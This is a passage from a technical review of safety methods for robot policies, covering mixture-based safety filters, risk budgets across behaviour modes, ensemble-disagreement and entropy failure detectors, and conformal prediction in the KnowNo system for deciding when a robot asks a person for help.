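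Some filters are designed to keep to the proposed path. The one in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) keeps a robot on the path its diffusion policy proposed, because leaving that path could lead to states that were not in the policy's training data. This works well if the obstacle is a person who will soon move away, but a permanent obstacle requires a different path.

### Four manoeuvres in one objective

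The simulated car park measures 30 by 20 metres and has two goals on the left and two on the right. Jun and Joa trained four policies by reinforcement learning, one for each goal. At every step they simulate each policy forwards and use the four resulting trajectories as the component means of a mixture over whole trajectories.

They assemble this mixture by hand, unlike mixtures a network learns from demonstrations. A formula gives more weight to goals that are close and to goals the car is facing. For a car in the centre facing right, each right-hand goal gets about 39% of the weight and each left-hand goal about 11%.

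The filter should output a trajectory that is likely under this mixture P. Jun and Joa express this as minimising the reverse divergence KL(Q‖P), the mode-seeking direction, where Q describes the filter's output. The filter outputs a single trajectory x̂, so they write Q as a Gaussian centred on x̂ with a tiny variance v in every direction. The divergence then has two parts:

KL(Q‖P) = −H(Q) − E over draws x from Q of [log P(x)].

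The entropy H(Q) is (n/2)·log(2πev), where n is the number of coordinates in a trajectory. It is the same for every x̂, so it does not affect which trajectory is best. As v shrinks to zero, all draws from Q approach x̂ and the second part approaches −log P(x̂). The filter therefore solves

minimise −log Σₘ αₘ N(x̂; μₘ, Σₘ)

over the trajectories that obey the car's dynamics, respect its limits on speed and steering, and avoid the obstacles. Here αₘ, μₘ and Σₘ are the weight, mean and covariance of component m. In other words, the filter picks the feasible trajectory with the highest density under the mixture. The car carries out the first action, and 0.1 seconds later the filter solves the problem again. In the experiments, Jun and Joa also add penalties on control effort and speed.

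The swerve example shows why this can help a car whose preferred manoeuvre is blocked. Suppose 70% of demonstrators go to +2 m and 30% to −2 m, and a parked van now blocks everything from +1 m to +3 m. A filter that tracks only the more popular swerve picks +3 m, at the edge of the van, because no free position is closer to +2 m. Under the mixture, −2 m has about 115,000 times the density of +3 m. The right-hand swerve's larger weight improves the objective by only 0.85, whereas being five standard deviations from its centre worsens it by 12.5.

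For the car in the centre of the car park, the preference for a right-hand goal over a left-hand one is worth about 1.25. If the components are equally wide, a detour of about 1.6 standard deviations cancels this preference. The widths therefore matter as much as the weights. Jun and Joa set the widths using what they call a practical approximation.

They prove that the chosen trajectory's density is at least as high as the weighted density of any single component at that component's best feasible trajectory. This follows because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as each term, and the result doesn't show that the car will reach a goal. The proof also assumes that the solver finds the best trajectory overall, but their solver finds only local optima. In the van example, a local search that begins at +3.5 m would settle at +3 m, because it would have to pass through the van and the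 original obstacle to reach −2 m.

### One hundred parking scenarios

Jun and Joa ran 100 scenarios, in 50 pairs with the same starting state. In only one scenario of each pair, an extra wall blocked the side that the weights initially favoured. The positions of the other obstacles varied a little. A run succeeded if the car came within 1.5 metres of any of the four goals inside 50 seconds without a collision. The car's final angle did not matter, so the task is closer to navigation than to parking.

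They compared the mixture filter with two others. The single-mode filter tracks the trajectory with the largest weight. The parallel filter corrects all four trajectories separately and executes the one with the highest discounted reward over the planning horizon. These are the successes out of 50:

| Layout | Planning horizon | Single-mode | Parallel | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured side blocked | 1 s | 0 | 0 | 48 |
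| Favoured side blocked | 2 s | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Open | 1 s | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Open | 2 s | 50 | 17 | 49 |

The mixture filter succeeded in 98 of 100 scenarios with the shorter horizon and 99 with the longer one. The car had no collisions with any of the three filters. In the blocked layout, the car with the single-mode filter kept trying to go right and never reached a goal.

In the open layout with the longer horizon, the single-mode filter succeeded every time and earned an average return of 382, slightly better than the mixture filter's 360. So a car can manage with one manoeuvre if that manoeuvre is available and the plan is long enough. With the shorter horizon, the single-mode filter stalled in all 50 open scenarios too, so the wall does not explain all of its failures.

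Its scores of exactly 0 or 50 also suggest that the scenarios within each layout were very similar. If so, 50 successes in one layout are weaker evidence than 50 successes in different car parks.

The parallel filter differs from the mixture filter in two ways, and the comparison does not separate their effects. It solves a separate problem for each manoeuvre, and it ranks the results by their reward over one or two seconds. Jun and Joa attribute its failures to the ranking, because that reward leaves out what happens later. The experiment did not include a parallel filter that ranked its results by weighted density. Such a filter would often choose nearly the same trajectory as the mixture filter when the components are far apart. It would also start a search near each manoeuvre, which gives some protection against poor local optima.

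The mixture filter has a clearer advantage in computing time. It took about 80 milliseconds per step in both layouts, which fits within the 100 milliseconds between actions. The parallel filter took 237 milliseconds in the blocked layout and 351 in the open one. The size of the mixture filter's problem does not grow with the number of manoeuvres.

### Why no car crashed

All three filters had the same constraints, so the absence of collisions is not evidence that the mixture made the car safer. The constraints and the model kept the car safe, while the mixture affected whether it arrived.

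The simulation also made it easy to keep the car safe. All the obstacles stood still, and the car followed the same equations as the filter's model. In those equations the car reaches any commanded speed after one step, so it can brake from 3 m/s to a standstill in 0.1 seconds. That is a deceleration of about three times gravity, far more than an ordinary car can achieve. A car following a valid plan can therefore always stop before it hits anything.

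Jun and Joa acknowledge that their filter does not guarantee recursive feasibility, the property that a valid plan now ensures another valid plan at the next step. Wabersich and Zeilinger use a terminal set and a backup controller to provide this guarantee, but Jun and Joa's filter has neither. The simulated car's instant brakes largely made up for this. With realistic brakes or moving obstacles, the car could reach a state from which no safe plan exists.

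The simulated car also cannot reverse, so it has more trouble than a real car getting away from a wall after stopping in front of it. This probably lowers the results of the single-mode and parallel filters more than those of the mixture filter, because those two stop the car more often.

### A bound on lost performance

Jun and Joa also prove a bound on how much return the filter can cost:

return with filter ≥ return without filter − (√2·γ·A/(1 − γ)²)·√D.

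Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. A is the most that a single action can change the expected return from the policy's average in the same state. D is the largest KL divergence from the filtered policy to the original one in any feasible state.

At γ = 0.99, a common choice, the multiplier of A·√D is about 14,000. A much simpler argument almost always gives a tighter bound. Each filtered action can lose at most A relative to the original policy, so the total discounted loss is at most A/(1 − γ), or 100A, whatever the filter does. Jun and Joa's bound is tighter only if D is below about 0.00005. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed width, that corresponds to shifting the action by about 1% of a standard deviation, which is far less than the change from sending a car right to sending it left.

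The bound also requires D to be finite, which conflicts with the filter's derivation. As the variance v shrinks to zero, −H(Q) grows without limit. The derivation could ignore this term because it is the same for all trajectories, but the bound depends on the full divergence. If the original policy draws from a continuous distribution and the filter always returns one exact action, D is infinite and the bound is uninformative. Adding some randomness to the filter's output would make D finite, but probably still much too large for the bound to be useful.

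The measured returns are more informative. The unfiltered policy earned 528 on average in an empty car park, and the mixture filter with the longer horizon earned 366 in the blocked layout, 31% less. Part of that difference comes from the obstacles, which any policy would have to drive around.

### When someone else picks the mode

Jun and Joa's objective settles on one mode, but when the modes describe what a pedestrian may do, the filter has to guard against all the likely ones at once. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safe Control with Multi-Modal Uncertainty*, treat this as dividing a risk budget. Let ε be the permitted probability of violating the safety constraint, P(θᵢ) the probability of mode i, and pᵢ the probability of satisfying the constraint if that mode occurs. The filter needs

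Σᵢ P(θᵢ)·pᵢ ≥ 1 − ε.

It can accept more risk in an unlikely mode if it accepts less in the others.

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor towards a person who will soon be about 5 m or about 10 m ahead, with a standard deviation of 1 m in each case. The two positions are equally likely, and the robot may accept a 1% chance of hitting the person. If it guards only against the further position, it will advance 7.7 m. That is safe in 99% of the cases where the person is far away, but the robot almost always hits the person when they are near, so the overall risk is about 50%.

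A cautious alternative allows 1% risk in each mode separately, regardless of how likely the mode is, which limits the robot to 2.7 m. If the risk budget is instead divided between the modes, the robot can advance 2.9 m when the nearer position has a probability of 50%, and 3.7 m when the probability is 10%. At 0.5%, the robot can practically ignore the nearer position and advance 7.4 m.

Wei and colleagues prove that the least restrictive division of the budget uses all of it and makes every mode impose the same limit on the control. When the uncertainty does not depend on the control, a binary search finds this division. In their example, a car turns left with 99% probability, so a pedestrian could safely ignore a right turn. This is consistent with the 97.5% safety target they use elsewhere in the paper. With a 99% target, ignoring the right turn would leave no budget for variation in how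 the car turns left.

Pandya, Wei and Liu (2023), in *Multimodal Safe Control for Human-Robot Interaction*, tested the idea on a simulated person walking to one of three goals. The robot had to keep at least 1 m away while it estimated the person's goal from their movements. In the harder test, its ordinary controller steered straight at the person, and the target was to keep the distance in 97% of time steps:

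| Filter | Time steps at a safe distance | Size of the permitted control set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.8% | 3,600 |
| Guards only the likeliest goal | 90.9% | 1,289 |
| Same margin for every goal | 98.1% | 652 |
| Divided budget | 97.3% | 823 |

The filter that guarded only the most likely goal did not meet the target. In one run, the person had already set off towards another goal, and by the time the robot updated its estimate, a violation was unavoidable. Pandya and colleagues also show why the method cannot work when two modes are equally likely. A margin of three standard deviations covers 99.7% of one mode, but if the other gets no margin, the guarantee covers only about half of all cases. Dividing the budget met the target and left the robot 26% more freedom than equal margins did.

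In an easier test, where the robot drove to its own goals, all three filters met a 99.7% target. Dangerous encounters were rare, so guarding only the most likely goal appeared sufficient.

A single wide Gaussian over all the modes often leaves no safe option. Ren, Ahn and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty*, planned routes through two intersections from a real driving dataset, with a risk budget of 5%. None of their planners found a valid route using a single Gaussian for each of the other vehicles' positions, but all of them did using mixtures. The planned routes violated the constraints in at most 0.33% of 100,000 forecasts. Those forecasts came from the same prediction model the planners used, so the test does not measure how often real drivers would do something the model missed. "Prediction regions for pedestrians and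 vehicles" covers ways to calibrate such forecasts.

Ren and colleagues found that the best division of the budget among modes barely improved on giving every mode the same risk. The gain is also small in the corridor example (2.9 m against 2.7 m) when both modes are likely. Dividing the budget unevenly helps most when a dangerous mode is improbable, but that is also when an error in the mode's estimated probability matters most. If the probability of the nearer position in the corridor is actually 10% instead of 0.5%, the robot that advances 7.4 m has a risk of about 10%, ten times the budget.

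In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) explicitly assume that the distribution of the next state has only one mode.

### Moving crowds

A robot in a crowd cannot stay safe just by stopping, because people and vehicles can run into it. In *DiffCVaR*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot crossing a 12-by-12-metre area with 20 moving obstacles, each of which could continue forwards or deviate suddenly to either side. For each mode, their filter requires the average of the worst cases to satisfy a safety constraint. They trained the policy and the filter together, so the policy also learned how much risk and extra distance to allow for each obstacle.

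This robot collided in 2.6% of runs, compared with 41.8% for a standard reinforcement learning policy and 35.0% for that policy with the filter added after training. These figures overstate the benefit of joint training because the jointly trained policy also had a better network for processing the obstacles' movements. With that network and no filter, the collision rate was 19.6%. Adding a jointly trained filter with fixed settings lowered it to 14.4%. Most of the remaining improvement came from learning the extra distance, which alone lowered the rate to 7.6%.

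Wang and colleagues prove a lower limit on the probability of staying safe over a whole trip, but it is almost meaningless at their settings. They allow a total risk of 0.5 at each step, shared among the three nearest obstacles. Even with the tighter of their two formulas, the guaranteed probability of safely completing 70 steps, or seven seconds, is less than one in a million. A 97% guarantee over 70 steps with the simpler formula would require a risk of about 0.0004 per step. The proof also assumes that the filter can always satisfy its constraints. When fast obstacles make this impossible, the filter relaxes the constraints so that it can still return an action.

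## Robots that use ensemble disagreement to decide when to stop or call a human

A safety filter enforces constraints that an engineer has written down, but it does not detect when a policy reaches a situation unlike its training data. Many systems therefore add a monitor that stops the robot or calls a human when the policy's output looks uncertain. One common monitor uses disagreement within an ensemble of policies as a sign that the situation is unfamiliar.

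### Spread within members and disagreement between them

An engineer builds an ensemble by training M copies of a network from different random starting weights. Each copy may also get its own bootstrap sample, a dataset of the original size drawn with replacement from the demonstrations. The copies usually predict similar actions where demonstrations are plentiful, because they fit the same data there. Their predictions tend to differ elsewhere, where there is little data to constrain them.

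Suppose member i predicts an action with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². Choosing a member at random and drawing an action from it gives the ensemble's combined distribution, whose mean μ̄ is the average of the μᵢ. The expected squared action is the average of σᵢ² + μᵢ². Subtracting μ̄² gives the law of total variance:

Var(A) = (1/M) Σᵢ σᵢ² + (1/M) Σᵢ (μᵢ − μ̄)².

The left-hand sum is the average spread within the members, which engineers usually treat as aleatoric uncertainty. The right-hand sum is the disagreement between the members, which they usually treat as epistemic uncertainty. A disagreement alarm uses only the right-hand sum.

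In the evenly split swerve example, the alarm can be wrong in both directions. Regression policies all output 0 m, which causes a collision, but the alarm does not go off because they don't disagree. If five policies have instead each settled on one side, three at +2 m and two at −2 m, their mean is +0.4 m and their variance is 4 − 0.16 = 3.84 square metres. The alarm then goes off even though the data cover the situation thoroughly. A controller that ignored the alarm and executed the mean would also collide.

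| Five members | Spread within | Disagreement | Total variance | Mean action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each fits one wide Gaussian | 4.04 | 0 | 4.04 | 0 m |
| Each settles on one side | 0.04 | 3.84 | 3.88 | +0.4 m |

The two ensembles learned from the same demonstrations and have almost the same total variance, but the formula assigns nearly all of it to one component for the first ensemble and to the other component for the second. The split therefore depends on how the members represent the data as well as on how much data there is.

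Ensembles of generative policies can appear to disagree when they don't. If five diffusion policies have all learned both swerves around an obstacle perfectly, and the monitor takes one random draw from each, the draws usually fall on both sides of the obstacle. Variation within each policy then looks like disagreement between policies. Averaging the five draws would send the vehicle into the obstacle about 63% of the time. To measure disagreement alone, the monitor has to take many draws from each policy, which multiplies the computation in an already slow method.

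### Diff-DAgger

*Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) reports this problem in robots that ask for demonstrations. In DAgger (dataset aggregation), a policy acts, an expert supplies corrections in the states the policy reaches, and the policy trains again on the enlarged dataset. In the robot-gated version, the robot decides when to call the expert, often by checking whether the variance of an ensemble's actions exceeds a threshold. Lee and colleagues tested this check on a point that could travel around a circle in either direction. Ensemble variance distinguished unfamiliar positions from the demonstrated paths, but it was also high where the two paths parted.

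Their alternative uses a single diffusion policy and the loss that trained it:

1. For each recorded observation and action, add random noise to the action and measure the network's error in removing it, averaged over a batch of 512 noise samples.
2. Set a threshold at a high quantile of these errors, usually the 99th percentile.
3. During operation, compute the same error for each action that the policy generates.
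4. Call the expert if the error exceeds the threshold at one or two decisions in a row, depending on the task.

This method scores one action at a time, so the distance between two good actions does not affect the score. If the network has learned both swerves, it can restore a slightly noisy copy of either, so both get a low error. An action of 0 m should get a high error, because the network would pull its noisy copies towards one of the swerves. However, the same network generates and scores the action, so a confident mistake in an unfamiliar scene may also get a low error.

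Lee and colleagues tested the alarms on three simulated tasks: stacking cubes, pushing a T-shaped block and plugging in a charger. For pushing, the demonstrations came either from one expert who turned the block anticlockwise or from two who turned it in opposite directions. Each policy had enough training to succeed about half the time and then ran 100 episodes without help. The ensemble consisted of five diffusion policies. These are the shares of failed and successful episodes in which each method would have called the expert:

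| Task | Diff-DAgger, failed | Diff-DAgger, successful | Ensemble, failed | Ensemble, successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 88% | 23% | 81% | 69% |
| Pushing, one expert | 83% | 8% | 100% | 89% |
| Pushing, two experts | 100% | 48% | 29% | 10% |
| Plugging | 68% | 18% | 22% | 73% |

The ensemble's figures for the plugging task are doubtful. It flagged 22% of failures and did not flag 27% of successes, so its overall accuracy must lie between those two values, but the paper reports 37%.

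With two pushing experts, the ensemble missed 71% of failures. Lee and colleagues suggest that the experts' diverging paths produced high variance on the training data, which made the alarm insensitive. The threshold for this task was the 90th percentile of variance on the training data. If more than a tenth of the training states were forks like the one in the swerve example, with a variance of 3.84, the threshold would be at least 3.84. Five predictions with a standard deviation of 1.5 m in an unfamiliar place have a variance of only 2.25, so they would not trigger the alarm. Setting the threshold high enough to avoid false alarms at forks therefore causes missed failures elsewhere.

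The demonstrations from one pushing expert turned the block in only one direction, so multimodality does not explain the ensemble's false alarms in that case. Diff-DAgger also had its highest false-alarm rate with two experts, so it did not completely remove the difficulty of learning from multimodal demonstrations.

Better decisions about when to call the expert led to better policies. After the same number of demonstrations, the image-based pushing policy trained on two experts succeeded in 79% of episodes with Diff-DAgger, 71% with plain behavioural cloning and 59% with the ensemble. On plugging, the figures were 84%, 49% and 37%. On a real robot, Diff-DAgger stacked cubes in 16 of 20 attempts and put bread into a toaster in 19 of 20, compared with 12 and 16 for behavioural cloning. Twenty attempts are too few to establish a difference on either task. In the pushing task, a full round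 of updating took 0.54 hours, 7.8 times faster than with the ensemble, mostly because there was one policy to train instead of five.

### Failure detectors since 2025

Researchers have also moved away from ensembles in later detectors. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) left ensembles out of its comparison because they take a lot of computation and because random network distillation, which takes less, had outperformed them in earlier work. This method trains one network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar data, so large copying errors indicate unfamiliar data.

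Xu and colleagues got the best results with a score from a flow model fitted to the observations in successful demonstrations. The model maps each new observation back to noise, and the observation counts as unusual if the result is far from zero. They use conformal prediction on successful runs to set the alarm threshold, so that at most a chosen share of new successful runs should ever cross it, assuming the new runs come from the same conditions.

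The detectors were judged by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs they flagged and the share of successful runs they didn't. The best detector in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on two real tasks with towels. Choosing the best detector after seeing the results inflates these averages, so a single detector fixed in advance would do worse. When the real robot started with a crumpled towel or one of a new colour, thresholds calibrated in familiar conditions sometimes flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones.

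Xu and colleagues' flow-based score does not use the policy's actions, so it raises no false alarm when a familiar scene offers two good routes, but it also raises no alarm if the policy steers between them. STAC, an earlier detector, samples 256 action chunks at each step and checks whether they are consistent with the previous batch. This took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 for the flow-based score.

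*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) still uses the actions but measures their entropy instead of their variance. Entropy is low when the probability is concentrated in a few narrow clusters, however far apart they are. Adding a second, equally likely swerve to the first multiplies the variance by 101, from 0.04 to 4.04, but raises the entropy by only 0.69 nats. Replacing both swerves with one wide Gaussian of the same total variance raises the entropy by a further 1.61 nats. Entropy can therefore distinguish a choice between clear options from a vague guess. It still can't detect five policies that agree on 0 m, because their agreement gives the lowest entropy.

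The FIPER detector estimates entropy from a batch of sampled action chunks by sorting the values at each future time step into bins. It raises an alarm only if the entropy is high and random network distillation marks the recent observations as unfamiliar. Over three simulated and two real tasks, the entropy score alone reached a balanced accuracy of 74%, compared with 68% for STAC, and the combination reached 78%.

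The combined detector caught 91% of failures in its best configuration but also flagged 35% of successful runs. The threshold behind those figures does not guarantee a limit on false alarms. With a threshold that does, FIPER flagged 16% of successful runs and caught 72% of failures, and the average alarm came after 47% of the maximum episode length instead of 30%. The guarantee covers only successful runs in familiar conditions, but the tests also included altered conditions. It does not limit missed failures, since Römer and colleagues deliberately used no failure data.

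Some methods use evidence other than ensemble disagreement. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) reads the internal activations of a large robot model, and *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) uses a vision-language model to discard anomalies that don't threaten the task.

### Whether an alarm is worth acting on

An accurate alarm may still come too late, or do more harm than the failure it prevents. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation by saving the state of the robot and its policy throughout each run, then restarting from those states with different responses. One of their two policies failed in 66 runs on a varied version of the LIBERO tasks. Only 14 of these runs had a saved state from which continuing offered a reasonable chance of success. With a fixed recovery manoeuvre (pause, release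 the object, retreat and try again), the number rose to 33. In other conditions the same manoeuvre reduced the number of recoverable runs, so the value of an alarm depends on what the robot does next.

They also worked out when stopping and resetting saves time. In those tests, 14% of runs failed, and letting a failure run to its time limit cost about 0.23 of a reset. A false alarm cost about 1.24 resets, because it threw away a run that would have succeeded. A perfect detector that caught every failure at once would break even at a false-alarm rate of about

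(0.14 × 0.23) / (0.86 × 1.24) ≈ 3%.

In the main tests, none of the real monitors clearly did better than never intervening. One measured disagreement among eight actions drawn from the policy π0.5. It falsely flagged only 2.3% of successful runs, but acting on its flags was still estimated to be slightly worse than ignoring them.

These results don't justify leaving monitors out of dangerous machines, because all the failures were timeouts, which wasted time but damaged nothing. If each failure had also caused damage equivalent to ten resets, and a perfect detector had prevented it, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate would be about 57% by the same calculation. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also did not test human help.

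Detection scores can be misleading when failed runs last longer than successful ones. In their data, every failure lasted until the time limit, so counting elapsed steps was enough to separate failures from successes perfectly. When one monitor was limited to the early part of each run, its accuracy at ranking failures above successes fell from 0.98 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance.

### A suturing robot driven by the average of an ensemble

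In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025) use an ensemble both to raise an alarm and to control the robot. They trained several diffusion policies (their illustration shows four) on the same set of about 100 simulated demonstrations of pushing a needle into a suturing pad. The policies differ only because of randomness in training. Each one receives the endoscope image and the robot's joint positions and predicts eight future actions. The system averages these predictions, and the robot executes the first four actions of the result.

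The largest entry in the covariance matrix of the predictions measures uncertainty. The team recorded this entry's usual range in familiar conditions, and a statistical test at the 5% level flags unusual values. In the intended system, an unusual value returns control to the surgeon. A separate control barrier function keeps the needle inside an ellipsoid around the wound so that the robot can't tear the tissue by pulling the needle out.

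They tried several disturbances:

- When the needle dropped at step 8, the alarm came only at step 30, possibly because the pad and the instrument hid most of the needle from the camera.
- Moving the camera to a poor angle triggered the alarm for much of the run.
- Moving the pad before insertion often caused no alarm, because the new position resembled others in the training data, and the robot corrected its approach.
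- Moving the pad after insertion created a state absent from the training data, and the alarm came around step 70.

The evidence that this would protect a patient is limited. The alarm was displayed but did not stop the robot. The test used the highest uncertainty among the repeated runs of a scenario (12 for the dropped needle), so one uncertain run could trigger the alarm even if the other 11 would not have. The paper does not report a detection rate for single operations or a success rate for insertions. The team demonstrated the barrier function on a recorded trajectory because the simulator was too slow to run it live.

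The mean of several safe predictions is also safe if the safe actions in that state form a convex set, meaning that every weighted average of them is safe. The mean is often better than any single prediction. When four members have independent errors of equal size around the same correct action, averaging halves the typical error. It doesn't reduce errors that the members share, such as those caused by an object hidden from the camera.

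The suturing task probably met this condition most of the time. A program that knew the exact positions of the needle and the entry point generated all the demonstrations, so its approaches to the same point probably varied little. Human surgeons might vary more. In the bowel-grasping task, where Datres and colleagues recorded approaches to two sides, the mean led straight to the forbidden tissue. Empleo and colleagues say that choosing between passing an object on the left and on the right is an unsolved problem for their uncertainty estimate, but it would also make their mean action unsafe.

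Orientation needs separate care because the policies represent part of the gripper's rotation as two unit vectors, and averaging unit vectors can shorten them. The average of two vectors 10° apart has a length of 0.996, so small differences do little harm, but the average of two opposite vectors is zero, which specifies no rotation.

An engineer could reduce the risk by grouping the members' predictions before averaging, then executing the mean of one group and measuring uncertainty within that group. In the swerve example, the vehicle would go to +2 m instead of +0.4 m. Grouping would not show whether the groups were good alternatives or different guesses, so the robot would still need to call a human when the predictions split in unfamiliar surroundings.

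### An alarm that rarely went off

Disagreement can also guide training. In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026) tested an existing method, DRIL, on a simulated racing car. Five cloned policies form the ensemble. A learner then practises on the track and receives a reward of +1 when the ensemble's disagreement is below a threshold and −1 when it is above. The threshold is the 98th percentile of disagreement on the expert's data. The reward is meant to keep the learner in situations that the expert demonstrated.

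With one demonstrated lap, DRIL's best checkpoint scored 61% or 112% higher than the best cloned policy, depending on the expert. With 20 laps from an expert whose actions always stayed within the car's limits, cloning alone did best, scoring 794. DRIL with the same type of learner scored 738 at its best checkpoint but had fallen to 267 by the end of training.

That learner used a Beta distribution, which produces only actions within the car's limits. Its disagreement score rarely crossed the threshold, even when the car was driving badly or leaving the track, so the reward stayed at +1 and gave the learner almost no guidance. Petrazzini and Antonelo attribute the Beta policies' decline to this. It can't be the whole explanation, because learners with Gaussian outputs also got worse, in one case from 802 to 218, even though their disagreement scores sometimes crossed the threshold. Petrazzini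 and Antonelo trained each configuration only once.

The formula for the score may contribute to the silence. For an action a and an ensemble covariance Σ, it is

u = aᵀΣa,

so it grows with the square of the action's size. For the five policies split between +2 m and −2 m, the safe swerve to +2 m scores 4 × 3.84 = 15.4, while the collision at +0.4 m scores 0.16 × 3.84 = 0.6. An action of exactly zero scores zero however much the policies disagree. A monitor built on this formula would be least sensitive to going straight ahead, so the disagreement should be measured independently of the action's size.

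### Proving that a policy stops in time

All these alarms assume that randomly trained members will disagree where it matters. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) instead chooses members for that purpose and proves guarantees for the result. The learner gets an expert's observations and actions from a training environment. It gets only the states the expert visited from the test environment, where the same actions may have different effects. The policy should rarely stop in the training environment, and its cost in the test environment should be little higher than the expert's up to the moment it stops.

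For policies that give one action per state, the method works as follows:

1. Find every policy in a chosen class that reproduces all the training demonstrations exactly.
2. Pick one of them to control the machine.
3. From the rest, choose a small set of validators that disagree with it as early as possible on the test trajectories.
4. Run the chosen policy and stop at the first state where any validator would act differently.

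The expert's policy is among the candidates, so a large enough set of validators would stop the machine before it departed from the expert. The main result is that a small set is enough. If K validators and one challenger are drawn at random from the same distribution over candidates, then by symmetry the probability that the challenger alone disagrees first is at most 1/(K + 1). A game-theoretic argument extends this average bound to every possible challenger, including the unknown expert. The required number of validators therefore depends on the permitted risk, not on the length of the task.

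With n trajectories from each environment and N candidate policies, the bounds on the stopping rate and the extra cost (as a share of the maximum possible cost) both shrink roughly as √(ln N / n). The constants are large, so even with 58,000 trajectories from each environment, a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, the theorem only limits the stopping rate in training to about 7% and the extra cost to about 28% of the maximum. For a network with a million 32-bit weights, the same bounds would require about 1.6 million times as much data because the weights have so many possible settings.

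The guarantee also rests on assumptions that a robot may not meet. The expert must belong to the chosen class, although a weaker version of the theorem allows for some mismatch. Someone must record the expert in the test environment before the policy runs there. Without a limit on how much the environments differ, the policy may stop immediately in the new one. Stopping must also be safe, because the basic guarantee doesn't account for harm that occurs afterwards.

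Demonstrators who choose different sides at the same state break the method for single-action policies, since no such policy can reproduce both choices. Goel and colleagues therefore have a second version for policies that output probabilities. It adds up the squared Hellinger distance between the policy and each validator along the trajectory, and stops when the total passes a threshold. For distributions p and q over actions, this distance is

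1 − Σₐ √(p(a)q(a)).

The distance between two policies is zero if each gives both swerves a probability of one half, even if their random draws go to opposite sides, and one if they are committed to opposite sides. Comparing whole distributions avoids the false alarms that single draws cause when a policy could swerve either way, but the guarantee is weaker and improves more slowly with additional data. Another version covers handing control to the expert and assumes that the expert takes over immediately.

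The only experiment used a simulated lunar lander that learned in still air and then faced wind. Each of the 20 trials used three validators and 30 trajectories from each environment. With a suitable threshold, the lander handed over control often in wind and almost never in still air. Computing the validators as the theory prescribes was impractical, so Goel and colleagues used a simpler search that the proofs do not cover.

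## A household robot that asks when several instructions fit

A robot may need help even in a familiar scene, because an instruction can fit more than one action. Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The robot can't average two bowls, but it can pick the metal one and start a fire. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built KnowNo to decide when a robot should carry out such an instruction and when it should ask what the person meant. It works as follows:

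1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, then writes four different next actions. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list.
2. The language model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is correct. Its probabilities for the letters A to E become the options' scores.
3. KnowNo keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
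4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose from the remaining options, and the person stops the robot if the right one is missing.

### How calibration sets the threshold

A language model may give a probability of 0.9 to answers that are right only 60% of the time. Split conformal prediction allows for this without changing the model. An engineer collects n calibration tasks and labels the correct action in each. If f(x, y) is the probability that the model gives to action y in situation x, the nonconformity score of calibration task i is

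sᵢ = 1 − f(xᵢ, yᵢ).

A high score means that the model gave the correct action little probability. Let δ be the permitted error rate, and let

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The cutoff q is the k-th smallest calibration score. For a new situation x, the prediction set contains every action y with 1 − f(x, y) ≤ q. If k is larger than n, the set contains every action.

The guarantee requires the calibration tasks and the new task to be exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Tasks drawn independently from one distribution meet this requirement. The engineer must also finalize the model before calibration, using separate data. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) attributes the word "split" to this division into training and calibration samples.

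*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives a formal version of the following proof. The same fixed formula produces all n + 1 scores, so the scores are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the new task's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. It is at most q exactly when its rank is k or lower, which has probability k/(n + 1). The set contains the correct action exactly when that action's score is at most q, so the probability that it does is also k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − δ. Ties can only raise this probability.

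With 99 calibration tasks and a 90% target, k is (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.75. KnowNo then keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.25. If the robot is asked to bring the Coke, the model might assign 0.88 to the Coke, so the set contains only that option and the robot fetches it. For the bowl, the model might assign 0.55 to the plastic one, 0.31 to the metal one and 0.14 to the other options together. Both bowls pass the threshold, so the robot asks which one is meant.

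A 99% target requires at least 99 calibration tasks, and a 99.9% target requires at least 999. With fewer tasks, the set always contains every option.

Tasks with several steps need a different score. If a robot had an independent 90% chance of choosing correctly at each of five steps, it would get the whole task right only 59% of the time. The steps are also not exchangeable, because early actions change the later scenes. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one calibration example and score it by the lowest probability the model assigned to the correct action at any step. The resulting threshold keeps the correct action among the robot's candidates at every step of a task, at the chosen rate.

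### How often KnowNo succeeded and how often it asked

Coverage also depends on which tasks happen to be in the calibration sample. With 99 tasks and a 90% target, about one sample in 100 would give true coverage of 82% or less. Ren and colleagues used 400 tasks and tightened the threshold so that the target would hold for 99% of calibration samples. By their formula, an 85% target then requires calibrating for about 89%.

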